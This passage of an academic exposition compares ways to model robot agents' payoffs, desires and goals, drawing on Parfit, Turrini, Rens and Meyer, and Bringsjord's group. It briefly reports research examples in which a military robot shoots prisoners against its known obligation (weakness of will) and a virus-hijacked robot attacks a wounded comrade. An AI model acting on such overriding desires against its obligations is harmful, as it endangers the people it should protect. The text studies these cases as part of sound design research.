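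A separate evaluator slot removes the awkward statement, since "good by s's standard" and "bad by r's standard" don't conflict. It doesn't fully answer Regan, though, because if s's standard is just whatever the engineer told s to maximise, a high number explains why s acted without justifying the act to anyone else. That is enough for controlling a robot, but not for explaining to Sam why s was right to leave his parcel until last.

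### Should the performer's identity matter?

Promises give the clearest reason for an agent's preferences to depend on who acts. If agent r has promised to bring a parcel personally, a delivery by another agent, s, doesn't keep that promise. Responsibility is another reason. If r scratches a wall, r or its operator should usually pay for the repair, even if s could arrange it slightly more cheaply.

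Many people also think that an agent has a stronger reason not to do harm itself than to prevent others from doing it. Suppose two other robots are each about to injure someone, and r could stop them both by knocking over a third person, who would be injured. If every injury counts as −1 whoever causes it, r should knock the person over, since one injury is better than two. The model of Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) assigns utilities to actions as well as to their consequences, so a designer could give knocking someone over its own utility of −3. Acting then scores −4 and doing nothing scores −2, so r does nothing. A critic can object that the two people r fails to protect suffer just as much as the one it spares. In reply, a defender can point out that a robot willing to injure one person to prevent two injuries is easy to exploit, because anyone could direct it at a victim by threatening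 two other people.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues against agent-relative aims on the grounds that they can be collectively self-defeating, meaning that if everyone successfully follows them, everyone's aims are worse achieved than if nobody had. In one of his examples, two fathers can't communicate. Suppose their sons, Tommy and John, each face a harm of size 2, which only the boy's own father can prevent, and a harm of size 5, which only the other father can prevent. Each father has time to prevent one harm. The table gives the harm Tommy suffers, then the harm John suffers.

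| | Smith helps John | Smith helps Tommy |
|---|---|---|
| Jones helps Tommy | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Jones helps John | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Jones reduces the harm to his son Tommy by 2 if he helps him, whatever Smith does. The same is true of Smith and his son John. If both fathers put their own child first, each child suffers a harm of 5, but if each helps the other's child, each child suffers a harm of only 2. Two fathers who only wanted to minimise the total harm would each have helped the other's son. Parfit concluded that common-sense morality needs revising for such cases, so that people do what would better achieve everyone's aims if they all did it.

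A defender could say that Jones aims to be the one who helps Tommy, not just for Tommy to be helped. Jones then achieves his aim by helping Tommy, whatever happens to John. But the problem returns if we change the case slightly. Suppose each father can either help his own son a little or enable the other father to help his own son a lot. If both choose the first option, each father personally does less for his son than if both had chosen the second.

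Another reply is that the fathers could solve the problem by making an agreement, without changing their aims. If they could talk, each could promise to help the other's child. The promise would give each father a reason to act that applies only to him, so caring about who acts would now help to solve the problem. This requires trust, because each father would still do better for his own son by breaking the promise. They might also arrange side-payments. An agreement doesn't help people who can't communicate, as in Parfit's case.

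One can also accept the result and deny that it counts against the aims, since each father, taken separately, did the best he could for his own son. Parfit accepted this kind of defence for theories about what is rational for an individual, but he thought morality was different because everyone is meant to follow it together. His argument is therefore especially relevant to an engineer who controls a whole fleet of robots. If each robot can help another robot's clients more than its own, she should give them all the same ranking of results. She can still let it matter which robot does a task when the client cares about that, as Sam does if r has promised to come in person.

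### Utilities for conditions

The function that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use to value fluents in their formal version of double effect has no argument for an agent:

μ : Fluent × Moment → ℝ.

Here ℝ is the set of real numbers. To get the net utility of an action of type α that agent a performs at time t, we add the utilities of the fluents it initiates and subtract the utilities of those it terminates, for every moment up to a horizon H:

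net utility = Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over initiated f − Σ μ(f, y) over terminated f ].

The doctrine requires this total to be greater than a threshold γ. Suppose r delivers at moment 1, and the horizon is moment 3. The delivery initiates "parcel upstairs", worth 2 at each moment, and "wall scratched", worth −0.5. It terminates "battery full", worth 1. The net utility is

(2 − 0.5 − 1) + (2 − 0.5 − 1) = 1,

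which passes a threshold of 0.5. With the horizon at moment 2, the total would be exactly 0.5 and the delivery would fail. The performer affects the result only through the fluents its action changes. If s made the same delivery without scratching the wall, it would score 2. The formula also keeps counting a fluent after it has stopped holding, so r gets full credit even if a clerk carries the parcel back down at moment 2.

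The formula needs another adjustment for the trolley problems. Switching the trolley towards one person saves two others, but nobody is dead when the switch moves, so switching doesn't terminate any deaths. On a strict reading, saving two lives therefore adds nothing to the total, and the action fails the test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate each scenario with and without the action, and comparing the two runs gives a more sensible figure. If each death counts as −1, one death instead of two is an improvement of 1 at each moment after all the deaths would have happened, which is above their threshold of 0.5.

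### Self-sacrifice and utilities for agents

The original doctrine forbids using harm as a means, even when the harm falls on the agent itself. Suppose an agent can save two people only by throwing itself in front of the trolley. The doctrine forbids this because the agent's death is the means of stopping the trolley. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, summarise a version that makes an exception when the agent knows that the bad effects are confined to itself. The original also requires that the action isn't forbidden and that its net utility is high enough. This version instead requires the agent to believe that both conditions hold, so the agent evaluates the action as well as performing it.

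The agent has to know that it is the one who will suffer. If r knows that robot 12 will be crushed but doesn't know that it is robot 12, it isn't sacrificing itself knowingly. It lacks what philosophers call a *de se* belief, a belief about oneself as oneself. The small calculus that Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler present in the same paper doesn't yet represent such beliefs.

The function μ can't express that a harm is confined to one agent, because it records only how bad a condition is overall. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* contains a function that can, although the paper introduces it to define emotions:

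ν : Agent × Fluent × Time → ℝ

μ(f, t) = Σ ν(a, f, t), summed over all agents a.

The agent in ν is the one who benefits or is harmed. A designer could define a bad effect f as confined to r if ν(r, f, t) is negative and ν(b, f, t) is at least zero for every other agent b. This condition is demanding. If a father dies saving two strangers, his death also harms his children, so it wouldn't qualify unless the designer ignored their grief and loss of support.

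The same paper applies the net utility formula to ν, which gives ν̄(a, e, t), the total utility for agent a of an event e that happens at t. The event can be another agent's action. With the belief operator, the designer can write

B(r, 3, ν̄(Sam, action(s, deliver), 2) > 0),

meaning that r believes at moment 3 that s's delivery at moment 2 was good for Sam. The formula names the evaluator, the beneficiary and the performer, along with the times of evaluation and performance. Govindarajulu and colleagues use beliefs like this to define being happy for someone. In the psychological model they draw on, an agent who is happy for another is pleased by an event that is desirable for the other, while one who gloats is pleased by an event that is undesirable for the other. The value of an event for Sam therefore doesn't determine how r responds to it.

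Admiration depends on the total utility over all agents. In that paper, r admires s's delivery only if r believes it has positive total utility and no bad effects, so a scratched wall rules out admiration. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) requires only a positive total, so r could admire the delivery despite the scratch.

These definitions don't allow evaluator relativity in Sen's sense. Although r and s can have different beliefs about what the delivery was worth to Sam, ν contains only one correct number. If Jones and Smith are both right to rate the same event differently, the designer has to add an argument for the evaluator to ν.

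### Comparing and adding payoffs

The sum that turns ν into μ makes sense only if one agent's numbers are comparable with another's. In the robots' table, robot r gets 6 for delivering at moment 1 and robot s gets 8 for delivering at moment 2, so an engineer with one parcel might give it to s. If she halves all of s's payoffs, s still makes the same choices, but its 8 becomes 4 and the parcel goes to r.

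Perhaps she should compare gains instead. By delivering rather than recharging, r gains 6 − 4 = 2 at moment 1 and s gains 8 − 3 = 5 at moment 2. The table shows how different scales for s affect both comparisons.

| Scale for s | s's payoff for delivering (r's is 6) | s's gain from delivering (r's is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 5 |
| All payoffs halved | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 subtracted from each | 5 | 5 |
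| All multiplied by 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Halving s's numbers reverses the comparison of payoffs but not the comparison of gains, which changes only if the engineer multiplies them by less than 0.4. Subtracting 3 from s's numbers also reverses the comparison of payoffs but doesn't affect the comparison of gains. She therefore has to assume that the two scales have the same zero and the same unit to find out which robot would be better off, but only the same unit to find out where the parcel would add more. She needs cardinal payoffs for both comparisons if she wants to add the results.

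She must also assume that payoffs at different moments count equally. If a payoff at moment 2 is worth only 70 per cent as much as one at moment 1, s's 8 is worth 5.6, which is less than r's 6. And she needs to weight the agents' preferences. Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis used to combine Alice's and Bob's preferences, supports a weighted sum but doesn't determine whose preferences should weigh more.

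Even on a common scale, adding payoffs can count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a parcel is worth 4 to Sam, and the robots r and s each add 4 to their own payoffs because they care about him. The sum of all three payoffs then includes 12 for a benefit of 4. An engineer can avoid this by adding only what each agent gets as a beneficiary. But this leaves out the robots' concern for Sam, which she needs to predict their choices, so the payoffs that best predict behaviour may be the wrong ones to add.

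We can put the agents on a common scale by setting each one's worst payoff to 0 and its best to 1. r's payoffs run from 3 to 6 and s's from 1 to 8, so both deliveries get 1. The gains become 2/3 ≈ 0.67 for r and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 for s, which slightly favours s. This method assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to every agent, which was false of the two travellers who ranked their holidays identically. The result also depends on irrelevant options. If s acquired a new task worth 15, its gain from delivering would fall to 5/14 ≈ 0.36, and the parcel would go to r even though neither delivery had changed.

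If two robots belong to the same firm, the engineer can avoid most of these problems by using pence earned as the common unit, because the firm is the only beneficiary. She can't do this for Alice and Bob, because an extra pound may matter more to one of them than to the other. Without a common scale, she can still reject a plan that is worse than another for every agent. That doesn't settle who should deliver the parcel, because each robot does better by delivering it itself.

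## Using payoffs and desires together or separately

If an engineer gives the robots only their payoffs, both set out for the same parcel at moment 1. Adding a desire that it be upstairs could prevent the wasted trip. Before she combines payoffs and desires, she needs to know whether they can contradict each other and whether the task requires both.

### Two senses of independence

Desires and payoffs are logically independent if every combination of the two is consistent. They are practically independent for a given task if a record of just one of them is enough to do the task. Two things can be logically independent without being practically independent. For example, a customer's address doesn't restrict what her parcel can weigh, but a courier needs both to price the delivery.

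In the deontic cognitive event calculus, desires and payoffs are logically independent, because no inference rule involves either. An engineer can therefore write

D(r, 1, holds(upstairs, 2))

payoff(r, deliver, 1) = −1,000

without contradiction, even if a delivery by r is the only way to get the parcel upstairs. If the −1,000 is a typing error, she won't find it by checking for consistency. Other logics connect the two records. Lorini derives an agent's desires from its ranking of situations, and Rao and Georgeff attach payoffs only to paths in the agent's goal worlds.

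### A linking axiom

A designer can connect the records herself with a linking axiom, a rule that makes an agent's desires constrain its payoffs. A natural first attempt is:

If D(a, t, φ), and α brings φ about while β doesn't, then payoff(a, α, t) > payoff(a, β, t).

The axiom fits the robots' table at moment 1, where r gets 6 for delivering and 4 for recharging, and s gets 2 and 1. At moment 2, r gets 3 for delivering and 5 for recharging, so the axiom implies that r no longer desires the parcel upstairs. This conclusion is too strong, since r might still want the parcel delivered but need power more.

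With two desires the axiom can fail completely. Suppose that at moment 1 r desires both that the parcel be upstairs and that its battery be full. Delivering achieves only the first and recharging only the second, so the axiom gives

payoff(r, deliver, 1) > payoff(r, recharge, 1)

payoff(r, recharge, 1) > payoff(r, deliver, 1),

and no numbers satisfy both. The desires themselves are compatible, because the parcel can be upstairs while the battery is full. They conflict only because each action achieves one without the other. Nor would a better option help. If the lift had a charger, r could satisfy both desires by riding up in it, but the axiom would still compare delivering by the stairs with recharging and produce the same contradiction.

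The axiom fails because it lets each desire decide the comparison alone. A weaker version considers them together:

If α satisfies every desire that agent a has at time t and that β satisfies, and at least one more of a's desires at t, then payoff(a, α, t) > payoff(a, β, t).

For any finite list of desires, we can meet this condition by making each action's payoff the number of desires it satisfies. If α satisfies every desire that β satisfies and one more, its payoff is higher. These may not be the right payoffs for the agent, but they prove the axiom is consistent. Here an action "satisfies" a desire if the desired condition holds afterwards, even if it held already. Once the parcel is upstairs, recharging also satisfies the desire about the parcel, so r gets no extra payoff for an unnecessary journey.

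For r's two desires, the weaker axiom does not rank delivering against recharging, so it allows all of r's payoffs in the table. It still rules out some mistakes. If waiting in the corridor leaves the parcel on the shelf and the battery low, waiting must have a lower payoff than delivering or recharging, so an engineer who typed 7 for waiting at moment 1 would get a contradiction.

The weaker axiom assumes that the list of desires covers everything that matters. It ranks a delivery that would burn out r's motor above waiting, unless the list includes a desire to keep the motor intact. The axiom also assumes that an action either satisfies a desire or doesn't. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, describe a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as he wants to keep to his diet. A low-calorie dessert that breaks the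 diet a little would be a sensible compromise, but it satisfies neither desire, so the weaker axiom ranks it below both the cheesecake and no dessert at all. Wassel and Thomason's own logic, which treats desires as rules with priorities and allows exceptions, has a similar problem. It gives the dieter two reasonable conclusions, to eat the cheesecake or to keep to the diet, and neither includes the compromise. They leave the problem open. A designer could solve it by using numbers to represent how far each option satisfies each desire.

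### When one record is enough

Payoffs are enough when the designer has listed the options, knows the payoff of each and doesn't need to explain the choice. If r is alone at moment 1 and can only deliver or recharge, the payoffs of 6 and 4 are enough to decide between them. They aren't enough if a clerk offers to take the parcel up, because the table covers only the robots' actions, or if Sam asks what r's trip was for.

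Desires are enough when any result that satisfies them is acceptable. If Sam needs his parcel by the end of moment 2 and nobody minds who brings it or what the trip costs, the engineer can accept the first plan that gets it to him by then.

She needs to record both payoffs and desires when some results are unacceptable and the acceptable ones differ in value. Suppose the payoffs are pence earned for the firm, so she can add them, and each robot recharges whenever it isn't delivering.

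| Who delivers | r earns | s earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r at moment 1 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 15 |
| r at moment 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 11 |
| s at moment 1 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 14 |
| s at moment 2 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 18 |
| Nobody | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 13 |

The desire excludes the last row, and the payoffs favour a delivery by s at moment 2. Here the engineer could have found the best plan from the totals alone, because that plan includes a delivery. But suppose s breaks down and the parcel reaches the building only in time for moment 2. Then r would earn 3 by delivering and 5 by recharging, so a program with only the payoffs would have r recharge and leave the parcel undelivered. If the firm has promised Sam a delivery, the engineer needs the desire to ensure that the parcel is taken upstairs, and the payoffs to see that keeping the promise costs 2 pence.

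### Goals that money can't outweigh

Turrini (2018), in *Endogenous games with goals*, builds this kind of priority into a game. Each player has a money payoff, π, for every outcome, and a set of goal outcomes. A separate utility function, u, combines the two:

uᵢ(o) = ωᵢ(πᵢ(o)) if o is one of player i's goal outcomes

uᵢ(o) = πᵢ(o) otherwise.

The function ω, called a boost factor, must rank every goal outcome above every other outcome while keeping the goal outcomes in order of their money payoffs. In one of Turrini's examples, the boost is 3. A player's best outcome outside the goal has a money payoff of −3, so one goal outcome gets −3 + 3 = 0, and another that is worth 1 more in money gets 1. The first linking axiom holds in such a game without contradiction because each player has only one goal, though that goal can be a compound condition.

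To see why Turrini keeps money apart from utility, suppose r's goal at moment 2 is to have the parcel upstairs. Delivering pays r 3 and recharging pays 5, so with a boost of 3, delivering gets a utility of 5 + 3 = 8. A rival firm now offers r 4 pence to recharge instead.

| | Deliver | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Money before the offer | 3 | 5 |
| Utility before the offer | 8 | 5 |
| Stored utility plus the offer | 8 | 9 |
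| Utility recalculated from money | 12 | 9 |

If the engineer calculated the utilities once and discarded the goal, r would accept the bribe. If she kept both records, the offer would raise the money payoff for recharging to 9 and the utility of delivering to 12, so r would refuse it and, for the same reason, any larger offer.

Turrini proves that every game with goals corresponds to an ordinary game with the same utilities. The goals can still matter, though, because the correspondence can fail once players promise each other side-payments before the game. Calculating utilities and then applying the payments doesn't always give the same game as applying the payments first, as r's bribe illustrates.

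Payments can also help players reach their goals. In Turrini's opening example, player a controls one light switch and player b another. Player a wants b's switch on, while b wants both on. Turning a's switch on costs player a 5, and turning it off costs 4. Player b's switch costs 2 either way. Without payments, a turns its switch off and b misses its goal. If b promises to pay 3 of a's cost for turning the switch on, a's cost falls to 2, and both players reach their goals. This arrangement isn't stable, because any payment above 1 would persuade a, so b could offer less.

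In ordinary games with three or more players, every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises can survive a round of promised payments. Turrini shows that this can fail when players also have goals. In the counterexample, all money payoffs are zero, and only player A has a goal, which requires particular choices from A, B and C. If C chooses differently, the outcome is an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing its own choice. It doesn't survive promised payments, because A can always promise C more for switching than C receives under the existing promises.

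The size of the boost also determines how much risk a player will take. Suppose r's attempt to deliver may fail and leave it with nothing. With utilities of 8 for success and 5 for recharging, r should try only if its chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. With a boost of 95, success would be worth 100, and r should try whenever the chance is above 5 per cent. Making the goal infinitely valuable would spare a designer from choosing a boost, but every gamble with some chance of reaching the goal would then have infinite expected utility, so expected utility could not rank them. Turrini also considers players who compare gambles by the probability of reaching the goal and use money only to break ties, and proves that some games between such players have no equilibrium.

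Some boosts give players an incentive to make empty promises. In Boolean games, where players control true-or-false variables and have goals written as logical formulas, the usual boost for reaching a goal depends on the player's highest possible cost. In one example, three players each control their own goal and can reach it for free, while an outcome in which all three fail would cost each of them 10. A player who promises to pay everyone's costs in that outcome raises its own highest possible cost from 10 to 30, which also raises its utility for reaching the goal by 20. Nobody will ever collect on the promise, so the player's utility rises without any real gain. A designer should therefore check what a boost depends on before letting agents make promises.

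### Desires that grow with neglect

Turrini's players have fixed goals, but in *Hybrid POMDP-BDI* (Rens and Meyer, 2015), the strength of an agent's desires changes as it works. The agent combines the goals of a BDI agent with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a version of the Markov decision process in which the agent is uncertain of the current state and assigns a probability to each possible one.

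A hybrid BDI-POMDP agent can use desires for tasks and numbers for preferences about how it behaves along the way. A robot may prefer to avoid damp places, where its parts would rust, but avoiding them is not a task it can finish. An ordinary BDI agent would have to add "and stay dry" to every goal. An ordinary POMDP agent would have to combine its preference for staying dry with all its tasks in a single reward function, and couldn't pursue one task at a time.

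Each goal g has a desire level, which the agent updates with the rule

new level of g = old level of g + 1 − satisfaction of g.

Satisfaction measures, from 0 to 1, how close the agent believes it is to the goal. The goal with the highest level becomes the agent's intention. If r starts with a level of 3 for getting the parcel upstairs and 2 for a full battery, it begins with the parcel.

| Step | Parcel: satisfaction | Parcel: level | Battery: satisfaction | Battery: level |
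|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

To prevent constant switching, the agent reconsiders only when its recent progress falls below a threshold. If r requires an average gain of 0.15 per step over its last three satisfaction values, it continues through step 4. After step 5 the average gain is only 0.1, so r reconsiders and goes to recharge, because 4.9 is more than 4.2.

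The levels never fall, and they record accumulated neglect rather than how much a result is worth. This causes trouble if a goal is impossible. If r has a parcel for someone who has left the building, satisfaction stays at 0 and the level rises by 1 at every step, the fastest possible rate. Once that goal has the highest level, no other goal can overtake it, so r will choose it every time it reconsiders. The designer needs a separate rule for abandoning goals.

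The planner doesn't use desire levels at all. At each step it scores a plan by

w × satisfaction + (1 − w) × preference,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, and it adds up the scores over the steps it looks ahead, discounting later ones. Suppose a short, damp route averages 0.8 for satisfaction and 0.1 for preference, and a longer, dry route averages 0.6 and 0.9. Ignoring the discount, r takes the dry route if w is 0.5, by 0.75 to 0.45, and the damp route if w is 0.9, by 0.73 to 0.63.

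Rens and Meyer tested the design in a simulated six-by-six grid. The agent's goals were to visit the four corners, and its preference was to collect items on the way. They report that the agent could do both even though its actions and perceptions were unreliable, and that the weight controlled the trade-off effectively. *A hybrid POMDP-BDI agent architecture with online stochastic planning and plan caching* (Moodley and Rens, 2016) describes a later version that can pursue several goals at once and reuse stored plans. In simulation it was faster than both a standard POMDP agent and the earlier hybrid, and better at reaching its goals. The new version changed several things at once, so this comparison doesn't establish how much the desire levels contributed.

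Alexandra Coddington's planner turns numbers into goals more simply. As Wassel and Thomason describe it, each motivation has a value, which is its current strength, and an importance, which is how central it is. When the value crosses a threshold, the motivation generates a goal, and a planner works out how to achieve it. For example, r's motivation to recharge might generate a goal once its battery falls below 50 per cent.

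Wassel and Thomason object that a robot with a 90 per cent charge may have good reason to recharge if it has nothing important to do and is next to a charger. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would have no goal to do so. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent would give it that goal, but it would have the goal even during an urgent delivery. They suggest a standing desire to recharge whenever the battery isn't full, with a priority that rises as the charge falls. At 90 per cent, the robot would then recharge if it was idle but finish an urgent delivery first. Coddington's threshold still has the advantage that the planner can ignore a motivation until it matters.

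### Acting against the higher payoff

At moment 2, r may desire that the parcel be upstairs even though it gets 5 for recharging and only 3 for delivering. If r recharges, nothing has gone wrong, because its need for power outweighed that desire. If r delivers, the engineer needs to find out why. The payoffs may have left out a promise to Sam, in which case the engineer should correct the 3, or a cable may be faulty. Or perhaps one part of r's program compares payoffs while another part, which responds to desires, controls its wheels, and this is the only case of the three in which it helps to call r weak-willed.

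Bringsjord's group defines weakness of will, or akrasia, as acting on a desire that overrides a belief about what one ought to do. The full definition, which Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce, also requires the agent to know that the forbidden action rules out the obligatory one, and to believe later that it should have done the obligatory one. The definition doesn't include payoffs, so r's delivery is akratic only if r believes that it ought to recharge. A designer could add a rule that an agent ought to do whatever has the highest payoff, but that rule would have obliged Vacura's vehicle to drive into the pedestrian.

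The group's 2014 paper uses a military robot to introduce the problem. The robot knows that it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge and desires to hold its fire, but it still decides to shoot. Its belief and this desire both count against shooting, so neither explains the decision. The formal definition supplies a cause by also requiring a desire for the forbidden action. The robot then has two conflicting desires, which a designer couldn't record consistently under the first linking axiom.

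The condition about later belief is less convincing. If the robot shoots and someone destroys it a second later, it never believes that it should have held its fire, so by the definition its action wasn't akratic. Yet the same mechanism caused the same act as when the robot survives. Thero (2024), who co-wrote the 2014 paper, mentions a return to the original belief, followed by regret, only as a condition that one might add. For an engineer, such a belief is more useful as a record of the failure than as part of its definition.

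In *Weakness of Will*, Haas (2014) draws on computational modelling and neuroscience to argue that agents act against their better judgment because separate systems within them interact badly. This supports treating weak will as a useful description. If r has two such systems, the engineer can study when one overrides the other. She might find that r ignores its payoffs whenever it can see the person waiting for the parcel, and she could then change which system controls its wheels. If r has only one system, which reads one table, calling r weak-willed is a modelling error that distracts her from a wrong number or a broken part.

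Self-control needs a similar diagnosis. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, simulate a robot that intends to help a wounded comrade. A virus takes over its actions and makes it attack him. The first version of the robot infers its intentions from what it sees itself doing, and absurdly concludes that it intended both to help and to harm. The second version checks whether it formed an intention to do what it is doing. It finds that it formed no intention to attack, so it shuts itself down.

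This check protects against outside control but not against weakness of will. An akratic robot acts on its own desire, so if it also intends the action, the action will pass the check. To catch it, the robot would have to compare the intention with its obligations, or with its payoffs if the designer trusts them more than the desire. Shutting down isn't always safe, since a robot that switches itself off on the stairs may drop what it is carrying.

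### Counting a desire twice

An engineer who uses both payoffs and desires can create a conflict by counting the same desire twice. Suppose r's payoff of 3 for delivering at moment 2 consists of 5 for the parcel's arrival minus 2 for the strain on r's battery. She then adds a desire for the parcel to be upstairs and gives r 5 points for satisfying it. Delivering now scores 3 + 5 = 8, more than the 5 for recharging, although r has no new reason to deliver. To award the 5 points separately, she should first remove them from the payoff, so that delivering scores −2 + 5 = 3, as before.

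She can test for this by asking what the payoff would be if r didn't care whether the parcel arrived. If the answer is −2 and the table lists 3, the payoff already includes the desire. Turrini avoids the problem by keeping goals out of the money payoffs. In Rens and Meyer's design, the desire levels only select the intention, so they add nothing to a plan's score. A designer could still count a desire twice there by including progress towards the goal among the agent's preferences.

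Desires derived from other desires need the same care. In Wassel and Thomason's logic, someone who wants to brush his teeth tonight also gets a desire for toothpaste. This desire has the same priority and disappears if he no longer needs to brush. Similarly, r may want the lift to come to the ground floor because it wants the parcel upstairs. If each desire earns 5 points, r gets 10 for calling the lift and delivering, but only 5 for delivering by the stairs, even if the stairs are just as quick. Once s has delivered the parcel, r no longer has a reason to want the lift, so its program should stop awarding points for calling it.
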